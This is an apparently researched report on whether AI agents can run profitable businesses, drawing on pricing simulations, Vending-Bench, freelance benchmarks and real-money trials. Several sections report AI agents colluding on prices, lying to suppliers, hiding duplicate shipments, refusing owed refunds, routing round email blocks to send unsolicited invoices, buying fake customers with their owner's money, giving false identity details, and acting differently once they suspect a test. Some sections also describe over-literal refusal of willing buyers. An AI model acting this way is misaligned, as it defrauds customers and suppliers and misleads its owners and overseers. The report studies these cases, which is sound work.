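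Simulations give some idea of how much competition reduces profit. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, each running a simulated vending machine for a year. Their average profit fell by about half, from $3,076 without competitors to $1,447 when they shared a location with machines run by other models. Nine of the twelve earned less with competitors, and the leading models' profits fell most.

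Sellers with equal access to models can still earn different profits, at least for now. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), eleven models took turns selling to the same 24 simulated customers, and their profits ranged from $266 to $2,976. GPT-5.4 earned the least with its reasoning switched off, but made $1,936 when it reasoned at length before setting prices. Any rival can gain this large advantage by changing a setting and paying for the extra tokens.

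### When prices stay high

AI sellers sometimes keep prices high instead of undercutting each other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise their profit over a long period and let them set prices repeatedly. The agents could not message each other, yet with two sellers, prices settled 22% above the competitive level. The premium was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. When one of two sellers had a shorter time horizon than the other, the premium fell to 10%.

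How the market is set up matters as much as the number of sellers. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents kept prices high when they chose a single price each round after seeing the full history of their rival's prices. Prices drifted down towards cost when agents worked from summaries of their own past profits and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five AI-run firms chose how much to produce and the market set the price. The four largest held back output, and all five earned at least the competitive profit.

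So competition does not necessarily reduce AI profits to nothing. But these experiments fix the number of sellers, and in an open market high prices attract new ones. Copying a profitable AI-operated business costs little, and Keppo and colleagues' figures suggest that a fifth seller would remove most of the gain. Prices could stay high for longer where something such as a licence, private data or a trusted name keeps newcomers out.

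Antitrust law also limits how an AI can protect its margins. Sellers who merely watch and respond to each other's prices are often within the law, but agreeing to fix prices is illegal. Some of the agents in Li and colleagues' simulation emailed competitors to propose such agreements, although nobody had told them to.

### Trading

An AI system that trades in financial markets doesn't have to find customers, but to outperform the market it needs an edge, meaning some ability to predict prices better than the market does. Holding shares while the whole market rises can make money without an edge. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, separated these two sources of return in 91 simulated runs with six models, using US share prices from 2020, 2022 and 2026. No run showed a statistically significant edge. In the median run, exposure to the market and to common investment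 styles explained 78% of the return. The models were small or mid-sized, so the strongest models available might do better.

*ForecastGym* (2026) tested models that bet on future events. The models lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar when they sold at the next checkpoint and about 4 to 6 cents when they waited for the outcome, though the second result is uncertain enough to be consistent with a substantial profit.

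A profitable trading rule may stop being profitable. One simple rule in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) is to buy a company's shares just before it announces its earnings. After costs, the rule gained 0.71% per announcement in 2020 and 0.04% in 2022, and lost 0.33% in 2026.

Edges also disappear because other traders find them. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models investors whose AI systems learn from the same data and so buy the same things, which moves the price until no profit is left. In the model, the profit from a trading signal halves in about 18 months at today's level of AI use, compared with five to seven years before AI, and the net gain is zero if every investor uses similar AI. These figures come from a calibrated simulation, not measured profits, but real agents do make the same trades. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton,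 Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,505 accounts that traded real money with one model. Nearly half of the active accounts bought the same token within an hour, and only 16% of all the accounts ended in profit.

An AI could keep looking for new signals as the old ones fade. *AlphaAgent* (2025) describes a system that does this for Chinese shares. Over five years its signals kept most of their predictive power, while well-known ones lost nearly all of theirs. But this was a test on past prices, which can overstate the performance of a model that has read about the period. Wang asked one model how individual shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, and its guesses had a 0.69 correlation with the real movements.

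A successful trader also has trouble reinvesting its profits, because large orders move prices against it. The Wealth Advisor reports that Jim Simons, the founder of Renaissance, removed the last outside investors from the Medallion fund in 2005 after finding that its returns suffered when it grew too large. The fund then held $5.4 billion. At 34.2% a year, that would have grown to about $1.9 trillion in twenty years if the fund could have reinvested everything, but it had been handing money back for years to stay small.

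### How long the return lasts

The compounding formula assumes a constant return, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a business starts at 10% a month, but its return halves every 18 months, as profits from trading signals do in Meng and Chen's model. Then $1,000 levels off at about $13,000, even though the business makes a profit every month. If the return halves every five years instead, the limit is about $4.9 million.

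To do better, an AI would have to replace each fading source of profit with a larger one, because it would have more money to invest. Simulated businesses can test whether agents can make these switches, and field trials can measure the net return after refunds and failed attempts, which simulations may miss. A trial of a few months gives little evidence of how long a return will last. Even the fastest growth in the table takes six years, and no business run by a language model has yet operated that long.

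## Simulated businesses and benchmark jobs

A simulation can take an AI model through a year of business without anyone waiting a year or losing money. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and tries to have as much money in the bank as possible after one simulated year. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, also runs real vending machines, and that experience gave it ideas for making the simulation harder.

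The model searches the internet for wholesalers, orders snacks and drinks by email, and moves deliveries from a storeroom to the vending machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or advertise one deal and then push another, and even a reliable supplier may deliver late or go out of business. Customers may write at any time to demand a refund. The machine costs $2 a day, and a model that misses more than ten daily payments in a row has to stop.

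A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens. It can't keep all of that in context at once, so it needs notes and reminders to act in November on terms it agreed with a supplier in March. Andon Labs found that the best models kept working at the same pace all year and got good prices by haggling or finding cheaper suppliers.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record in September 2026, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). These are some of the results:

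| Model | Average balance after one year | Average gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | $44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $41 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $29 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | $25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $24 |

Each average comes from only a few runs, and the margin of error is about $1,000 for Astra and $2,000 for Opus 5, so small differences in rank mean little. The improvement over time is much larger than these margins. Grok 4.3, a predecessor of Grok 4.7, finished the year with $35.

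The simulation is good evidence that a model can run a small business steadily for a year, but it gives almost no evidence about compounding. Astra turned $500 into $15,515 in a year, which equals growth of 33% a month, far above the 10% a month at which $1,000 becomes $1 million in six years. One machine can't sustain that rate because only so many people walk past it. Astra made about $41 a day on average, and once the machine is full, more money in the bank doesn't sell more drinks. An owner who wanted to make $1 million a year would need about 67 such machines, each with its own customers.

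Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, although it is one of the strongest models available. According to Andon Labs, as relayed by 新智元, the model recognized that it was taking a test. It recalled a description in which each product had a reference price, a basic level of sales and a fixed sensitivity to price. When a supplier went out of business, it treated this as a possible trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the poor result. Still, the model might do better in a real shop, where it would have less reason to treat its suppliers as fictional. The test could also overstate a model's ability, since a model that recalls how simulated customers respond to prices has an advantage it wouldn't have in a real shop.

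### Rivals and suppliers

In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each tries to maximise its own balance. In four games between the three newest models in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Claude Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. These were 27%, 12% and 25% lower than the balances the same models reached alone. Competition reduced their earnings less than those of the twelve models that Li and colleagues tested, whose average profit fell by half.

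Some models tried to avoid competing by fixing prices, though income from a real cartel wouldn't be lawful. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, so a finding about one version of a model may not apply to the next.

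All three September models lied to suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had paid, cut them by about a fifth and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those amounts for months. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked the first supplier for and not received. The second supplier matched that price.

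GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most refund requests.

Hard bargaining is legal, but inventing a price history to get a discount can amount to misrepresentation, and withholding a refund that is owed breaks a contract. Some of what these models earned would therefore not be lawful income. A cheated customer may complain, but a supplier that takes ten cents off a can because of an invented quote doesn't know it was deceived. An AI-operated business could do this for years and still look honest to its bank and the tax office.

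However, deception doesn't seem necessary for success. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it made more money than any of the three models that did. It is also unclear whether models would lie as much in real trade. A model may lie more freely if it thinks its suppliers are fictional, or behave better than usual if it suspects that testers are reading its emails. Lies might also work less well on a real wholesaler, who could ask to see the invoice.

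### Freelance jobs

An AI could also sell its own work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests this with 240 projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, including animations, floor plans, logos and data analysis. Half of them took the human professional more than 11.5 hours. The median price was $200, and the average was $633 because a few projects cost much more.

The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three experts then compare its work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

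When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 the record was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In October 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports another large gain for Fable 5.2 in November.

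Larger budgets and better tools contributed to the rise, as well as better models. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. By mid-2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised their drafts. A real business could use the same aids, but it would have to pay for them.

The freelance ranking differs a lot from the vending machine ranking. Opus 5.5 was first on freelance work in October but made the least money of the seven models in the table. Fable 5.2, which then made a large gain on freelance work, came only twelfth at shopkeeping. An AI that does a job well may still be bad at buying stock, so a high score on one of these tests doesn't show general business skill.

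A freelancer that completes one project in five can still lose money. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project, it would have spent about $950 per project that a client would accept, well above the average price of $633. Opus 4.8 succeeded on only 8.3% of projects, but its budget was $50, so it would have spent at most about $600 per accepted project, close to breaking even. The true costs were lower because the agents often stopped before reaching the limit, but these estimates leave out the marketplace's commission.

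An agent could improve these figures by choosing its jobs. The first successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, so an agent that offered only those services would fail less often. It could also look for projects that take people longer, which usually pay more. The Center for AI Safety found that AIs were no less likely to succeed at these than at shorter ones.

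But an agent also needs to know when its work is good enough to send, and AIs are bad at this. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of human experts. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and unusable. A client might pay for the work and not discover the problem until the builder opened the file.

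The benchmark is also easier than real freelancing because it excludes projects that involve dealing directly with the client. The AI never has to win a contract, clarify a vague brief or handle a client who has changed her mind. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained. Results on tasks from a real workplace support their point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

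### Trading on past prices

A vending machine that nobody stocks loses $2 a day, so any profit comes from the model's work. In financial markets, an investor can get roughly the return of the whole market without doing any work by buying a passive index fund, which holds all the shares in a market index. A model that gains 12% in a year when the index gains 15% has done worse than the fund, even before subtracting the cost of inference.

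In Wang's simulations, no model significantly outperformed the market. Such tests usually replay past prices, which a model may remember, as with Fable 5.2 on Vending-Bench. They also tend to let the model buy at the historical price however large its order is, which makes a strategy that has to invest a large sum look better than it is. Live trading contests avoid the memory problem, but the sums in them are usually too small to test how large orders affect prices.

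### Agents that have to pay their way

Trade between AIs also matters, because pessimists worry that many small AI-run businesses could act together. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether agents would start to trade with or support each other without being told to. Each simulated world had six identical agents and lasted 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus 0.08 each time it called its model, and was removed if it ran out. Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could also message each other, vote and transfer energy.

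In a preliminary world without puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages but never transferred any energy. In the twelve main worlds, which had puzzles, they made 86 transfers, including loans and gifts to agents that were about to run out. Of 34 transfers to agents with too little energy for the next day's charge, 32 covered the shortfall. So agents sometimes support each other without instructions, but the amounts were small and far from a common fund. The average transfer was about 1.6 units, roughly half of one day's charge, and two worlds had no transfers at all.

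The agents also competed. In half of the main worlds, they elected an agent to hand out the puzzles, and the winners gave themselves more puzzles than they would have received by chance. Inequality rose, although fewer puzzles went to waste. Zhang and Shang then ran four worlds in which energy no longer mattered, so no agent could drop out. Transfers almost disappeared, but the agents still held 89 contested elections and offered each other puzzles in return for votes. Evidently, they would compete for control of the work even when their survival wasn't at stake. But elections were one of the few things they could do, so this is weak evidence that an AI running a newsletter would want to control its industry.

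The agents also earned only about a quarter of the energy they used. In the twelve main worlds, they solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units, while their daily charges and model calls used about 3,800. The average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days. Solving every puzzle would have earned the agents in each world 70 units a day, more than twice what six agents needed. They ran out of energy because they solved too few puzzles, and lending only moved the shortage from one agent to another.

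### The costs of a real machine

Running costs look like much less of a problem for the vending business. According to Andon Labs, the computing for one simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6 Sol ran a real machine with the same sales, it would make a profit of about $13,800 after paying for its computing. But a person would have to fill the machine and collect the cash, which the simulated agent does with a software command. Two one-hour visits a week at $25 an hour would cost $2,600 a year. US federal corporate income tax would take 21% of the rest, leaving about $8,900.

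That is still an excellent return on $500, but $2 a day is very little for a machine and a place to put it in San Francisco. If they cost $33 a day, there would be no profit.

The simulated agent also starts with a bank account, an address and an employer that has already arranged the site. A real business needs someone to pass the bank's identity checks, sign the agreement with the landlord and apply for any permits. An attentive owner can do all this in a few days, and an absent owner probably did it years ago. An AI without an owner might never complete these steps, even if it is good at negotiating prices.

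These tests supply customers or work, which are harder to replace than paperwork. People walk past the simulated machine every day, the freelance projects come with a brief, and Zhang and Shang's agents got three new puzzles every morning. A new online shop has to find its own visitors. One of the shops in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AIs start real businesses, had made four sales and lost $177.

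## Trials with real money and real customers

That shop, Santa Picked Up, was one of fifteen in a field trial that began on 30 November 2026. Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each, with $1,000 in capital per business and 77 hours to make a profit. All fifteen lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742.

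Andon Labs gave every business a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, email and a browser. The models generated the business ideas, built the websites and looked for customers. The rules allowed no human help, though Astra made 21 requests for it. The rules also banned unsolicited messages and required the models to give refunds readily, deliver within 24 hours and offer something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

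In this table, spending is revenue plus loss. It leaves out the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Fable was the only model that sold steadily, so its figures are the best indication of how far an AI was from making a profit. It spent $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. All the buyers in the trial came through Google Ads. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At that rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, almost enough to cover Fable's spending.

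Fable's five businesses had very different results, according to Andon Labs' list. Rescheck Desk, which sold builders the energy reports they need for permits, took in $316 from four orders, or 70% of what it spent. Same Day Funeral Programs took in slightly more ($338 from two orders), but it spent $841 and made the largest loss of all fifteen businesses. Santa Picked Up also had four customers, but they paid at most $44 between them. A sensible owner would close most of these shops and try to make Rescheck Desk profitable, but Fable had little time to do that in 77 hours.

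Astra came first because Andon Labs ranked the models by profit. It took the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away willing buyers, and it spent only $65 per business on advertising. An AI this reluctant to spend won't lose much, but it won't get rich either. Andon Labs said Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". The calculation was right in this contest, since $1,000 left in the bank would have beaten all fifteen businesses, but Astra could hardly have known that in advance. Andon Labs thought the conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data, as 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports.

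According to Faisal, Andon Labs concluded that no current model can make a business profitable without human help, but that the best ones are not far off. The trial can't really show how far off they are, because each model had only five businesses, which traded during the Christmas season, and no human founders took part for comparison. Most human founders would probably have been losing money on the third day too. The 4% figure is also a demanding standard, because many human-run shops have had years to improve their websites and collect reviews.

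### What the computing costs

The losses would be larger if they included the cost of running the models. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gives that cost for a similar trial. Seven agents, each based on a different model, had 72 hours and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Each had its own computer, email address and Stripe account for taking payments, plus $300 in the bank.

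The agents used about $2,800 worth of inference, or $133 per agent per day, and spent another $360 on purchases, or $17 per agent per day. Each agent therefore needed about $150 a day in revenue to break even. One sold code audits at prices from $49 and would have needed about three buyers a day at that price. In three days, the seven agents together attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers. Their only income was $5 that the agent running on Grok 4.5 paid itself.

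An agent that works without pause costs more than $133 a day. Almost all of the seven agents chose to sleep for most of the trial, one for over 40 hours in a row. Bottleneck Labs stopped two of the seven after complaints. In Bottleneck Labs' earlier trial, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, a single agent read 321 million tokens in 24 hours, more than the seven read in three days. Bottleneck Labs put the loss from that trial at $447. Only $99.50 of that came out of the agent's accounts, so the computing presumably cost about $350.

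If the fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' trial used computing at $133 a day, their computing cost about $6,400 in total, more than twice the loss that Andon Labs published. This is a rough guess, because their models and the software around them differed from those the $133 figure is based on.

Even if the price of inference falls only threefold a year, the low end of current estimates, $133 of inference will cost about $15 in two years. But Fable would still have lost $92 on every sale if computing had been free, because its main difficulty was the cost of finding buyers.

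### Finding customers

Bottleneck Labs put its first agent in charge of GutCheck, a working iPhone app with 61 users, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. The agent made some useful changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site where people launch new products, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. The app gained five users and made no revenue.

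The agent's one real success came through the founder of an online support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome. The agent emailed him to ask whether it could mention the app there. He agreed, but a bot check stopped the agent from posting, so it asked him to post on its behalf, and he did.

A slower experiment ran into the same problem. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes an agent called Tally, which had $100 and 60 days to bring in $10,000. It was not allowed to send spam, invent reviews or pretend to be human. Tally began by offering a $39 guide to running a business like its own. On the second day, it found another AI that had been selling similar kits for about 200 days and still reported no revenue.

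Tally later compared 27 other ideas and chose visual effects for makers of computer games. It produced two packs in three days and tested them in two versions of the game software. Two strangers reached the checkout for the $6 pack, but neither paid. After two weeks, the agent had neither earned nor spent any money, according to Running Unattended's *Week 2* (2026). It had about nine visitors a day. It forecast between $0 and $500 for the remaining 45 days.

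Tally's owner had opened the accounts and handed over a prepaid card, but after the second day he stopped answering its messages. The marketplace where such packs usually sell blocked the agent's browser at sign-up, so Tally needed him to create the listing. Most of its work sessions ended after about four minutes instead of the planned hour, usually with a note that the rest had to wait for the owner. His absence was a serious handicap because a new business keeps needing someone to open accounts, though an absent owner may be convenient for an AI whose business already has its accounts and customers.

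More agents don't necessarily sell more. The newsletter post *$4,999 spent. $207 earned. 7 products. The Day 30 Report is live* describes a software company with eleven agents and one human who only sets its direction. In ten days of active work, the agents completed 1,507 tasks and put seven products on sale, but they used $24 of computing for every dollar they earned. The company's first lesson was that its bottleneck was distribution rather than building products.

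This fits what economic models predict when all sellers have access to the same AI. If any agent can build an app in a day, an app is worth little until someone finds it, and the profit goes to whoever controls the customers' attention. In Andon Labs' trial, Google charged for the clicks whether or not the visitors bought anything. An AI would be in a much better position if it or its owner already had a mailing list or a well-known brand.

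### A vending machine, a shop and a café

In these trials, AIs have made a profit running only one kind of business, and it needs no advertising. In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let Andon Labs put a vending machine in its office and have Claude run it. In the first phase, which Willison describes in *Project Vend*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the office's messaging system. It was told to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

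The first AI manager was bad at business. It gave products away, turned down good deals and once hallucinated that it had a body. Later models did better, and by the end of 2025 the best ones could run a vending machine at a profit, according to a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account (technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*). This is important evidence of how fast models improve, but the machine had ready customers, who worked in the building and passed it every day.

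Andon Labs and Anthropic also put an AI-run snack machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters talked the AI into giving away everything in it. The business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporters were trying to break it, which most shoppers don't do. But ordinary shoppers also like free snacks, and word would soon spread about an AI manager that could be talked into giving them away.

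In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to a full shop. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes Andon Market, a boutique run by an agent called Luna, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and told Luna to make a profit. Luna found painters and contractors, interviewed applicants and hired three people at $22 to $24 an hour. It also ordered far too many candles, bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and scheduled staff so badly that the shop had to close for three days. Within about two weeks of opening, the shop had lost $13,000.

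By September, the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens. The true loss is probably larger than $40,000, because five months' rent alone is $37,500, which leaves almost nothing for wages and stock. Andon Labs may well be paying some of the bills from another account.

Rent and wages help explain why the shop loses money. The rent is about $250 a day, and one clerk for eight hours costs about $180 more. Luna sells mugs for $28, so even if it got them for free, it would have to sell about 15 a day to cover both. When a reporter from *IEEE Spectrum* spoke to one of the clerks an hour into his shift, two people had come in and neither had bought anything.

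Humans also do more of the work than "AI-run" suggests. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes a founder as saying that Andon Labs helped with the lease and that Luna sometimes struggled with permits. Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices, so Andon Market counts as an AI-operated business. But the clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignored its instructions, such as when it told him to check something in the back while nobody else was watching the shop. He also called it a decent manager because it was flexible about time off.

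Andon Labs put a different agent, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes descriptions of some of its early mistakes. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff expected them to explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

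In September both the café and the shop were losing money, with high rents and wages to pay, although PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) had described the café's business as booming about two weeks after it opened. Andon Labs says that the management gets noticeably better with each new model, and it expects both businesses to become profitable. It may be right about the management. A better manager could stop buying candles, but it would still need enough customers to cover a rent of $7,500 a month.

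### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test in which an AI starts with $100,000 and has a few months to make $1 million on a retail web platform. He meant it to replace the Turing test and to measure what an AI can get done instead of how well it talks.

Suleyman's test requires an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million in "a few months". Even if that means six months, the money must grow by 47% a month. No trial has come close. Luna also started with $100,000 and had lost two fifths of it after five months. Andon Labs' fifteen online businesses lost 18% of their capital in just over three days.

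An AI could fail Suleyman's test and still become rich. A business that grew by 10% a month would take about two years to turn $100,000 into $1 million. That would be far too slow to pass, but it is the sort of growth that pessimists worry about. It would also be much harder to study, because testers would have to leave an agent alone with a lot of money for years.

Trading is the obvious way to make money without having to find customers. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the start-up Nof1 held in autumn 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money for about two weeks. Two made a profit and four lost money. The best gained about 22%, and the worst lost more than 60%. The models traded with borrowed money, which makes both gains and losses larger, and with only six contestants, the winner's gain could easily be luck. Barton and colleagues provide better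 evidence from thousands of real-money accounts, few of which ended in profit.

Another weakness of all these trials as evidence is that people choose what to publish. A company that tests agents gets attention for their strange failures, while someone whose agent earns $5,000 a month has good reason to keep the method secret, because others could copy it in a day. Published trials may therefore make agents look worse at business than they are. On the other hand, people who sell courses and software for running such businesses have an incentive to report success, but Tally, which sold a guide, reported none.

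### From selling to deceiving

Several agents used methods that were deceptive or possibly illegal. In Bottleneck Labs' second trial, for example, an agent running on Qwen 3.8 offered to check the code of public software projects. It emailed their owners free reports until it reached its email provider's limit, then paid for a second service and sent another 113 messages before that service blocked it too.

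The agent noticed that Stripe emails invoices directly to customers, so they would get through when its own messages didn't. It sent strangers 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each, totaling $12,350, for work that nobody had ordered and it had not done. It considered whether this was too aggressive, but decided that someone who had received a free report could fairly be billed for the full one. The Grok agent also used Stripe invoices to bill strangers, for $81.

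The Qwen agent seems to have treated the invoices as advertising, but a busy company might still pay one, and billing people for work they never ordered can be fraud.

The Grok agent's main business was rewriting CVs. It collected hundreds of addresses from online threads where people were looking for work, and emailed them offers. One job seeker complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. These emails are less clearly unlawful than the invoices, because US law allows unsolicited commercial email if the sender is honest about who it is and stops when asked. The seven agents sent 2,797 emails in total.

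The GutCheck agent cheated its owner more than the public. As its deadline approached, it spent $99.50 of the company's money on fake customers by hiring 50 testers through a testing service and setting up the campaign to reward them for buying the app. It also sent a lot of email to existing users and changed the price six times in twelve hours, until the app was free. Its instructions were to grow the business, so it may have counted more users as success, whatever the cost.

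Some agents in these trials turned to spam and fraud even though neither earned them any money. Qu and colleagues expected agents to drift into both if they paid better than honest work. The GutCheck agent turned to them when other ways of reaching customers had failed and its deadline was near, and the Qwen agent sent its invoices only after email services had blocked it. An AI that gets rich through business will have found customers, so it may have less reason to cheat than these two did. But the Grok agent began its marketing with mass email, and some models in the vending simulation lied to suppliers while making good money.

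The instructions probably also matter. Bottleneck Labs told its agents to make as much money as possible and set no rules about how. Andon Labs and Running Unattended both banned spam, and neither trial produced anything like the invoices. Tally did publish two false statements, one about its delivery speed and one about another company's terms, but it corrected both. The trials also used different models, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the rules.

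More pressure doesn't always lead to more cheating. In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Chopra told two agents to make money "by any means necessary" and warned them that they would die if they ran out of tokens. The websites and emails were simulated. One agent, which believed it had 10,000 tokens left, kept reminding itself to obey the law and rejected several chances to cheat. The other was under far less pressure, with a million tokens, but it invented a name, birth date, address and education for a site that asked for its real identity. Neither earned anything. With only one run of each kind, the difference could be chance, and both agents suspected that they were in a simulation. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that desperation fully explains cheating.

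The worst behaviour in the real trials was easy to notice. Email companies cut the agents off because they sent too many emails, and angry recipients wrote back. Bottleneck Labs stopped the Qwen agent and cancelled its invoices as soon as it saw the complaints. If an AI tried to build a fortune this way, somebody would look for the person behind it before it got very far.

In Andon Labs' trial, Neon twice typed made-up birth dates into sign-up forms. Fable refused to do this, calling it "a false statement about identity". Astra would not even accept a website's terms of service on behalf of a business, which was reasonable, since accepting terms can create a contract and an AI has no legal personality. Because of such refusals, Fable and Astra passed tasks to a human that Neon finished on its own. Neon also promised customers things it did not yet have.

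An AI has no date of birth, so when a form requires one, an honest AI has to stop and ask its accountable principal, while a less honest one enters a false date and continues. Nobody loses money because of the false date, so nobody complains, and the business may still treat its customers well.

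## AI agents already earning or holding money

Outside planned trials, most information about agents with money comes from owners, promoters and journalists. Their reports can show that such agents exist, but not how often they succeed, because people whose agents lose money have little reason to announce it.

The best-known "AI millionaire" got rich from gifts of speculative tokens. Wealth of this kind is less reliable than income from a business that sells something useful, which can expect to sell it again next month. A gift may never be repeated, and a gain on a speculative token can vanish before anyone sells it.

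### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher from New Zealand, created the chatbot Truth Terminal in 2024. It is built on Meta's Llama model and posts jokes and manifestos on X, many of them about an obscene internet meme. That summer the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it an unconditional $50,000 in Bitcoin, according to *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025). The bot had told him it needed money for hardware, technical support and a stipend for Ayrey.

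In October 2024 an anonymous account replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to GOAT, a new memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke). Ayrey asked the bot several times whether it endorsed the coin. It kept saying yes, so he approved the post. People then sent GOAT and other memecoins to the bot's wallet, as investors often do when they hope a public figure will promote a coin. A month later, all the GOAT in existence was worth over $1 billion. Walker gives two figures for the peak value of the bot's own holdings in 2025, about $50 million and over $66 million.

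The bot's wealth was much smaller than the total value of the GOAT coin. A viral post quoted on the blog amistrongeryet in October 2024 valued GOAT at $150 million and the bot's share at about $300,000, or 0.2%. When GOAT had passed $400 million, the bot's wallet held 1.93 million coins worth $832,000, also about 0.2%, according to the online encyclopedia IQ.wiki. The same coins would have been worth only about $2 million when GOAT reached $1 billion, so most of the wallet's peak value must have come from later gifts and other coins.

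Truth Terminal is therefore very little evidence of whether an AI can run a business. The closest thing it had to a product was publicity, and the people who sent it coins had no contract for that. The Daily Dot was already mocking the idea that the bot was getting rich on its own, since the money came from donations.

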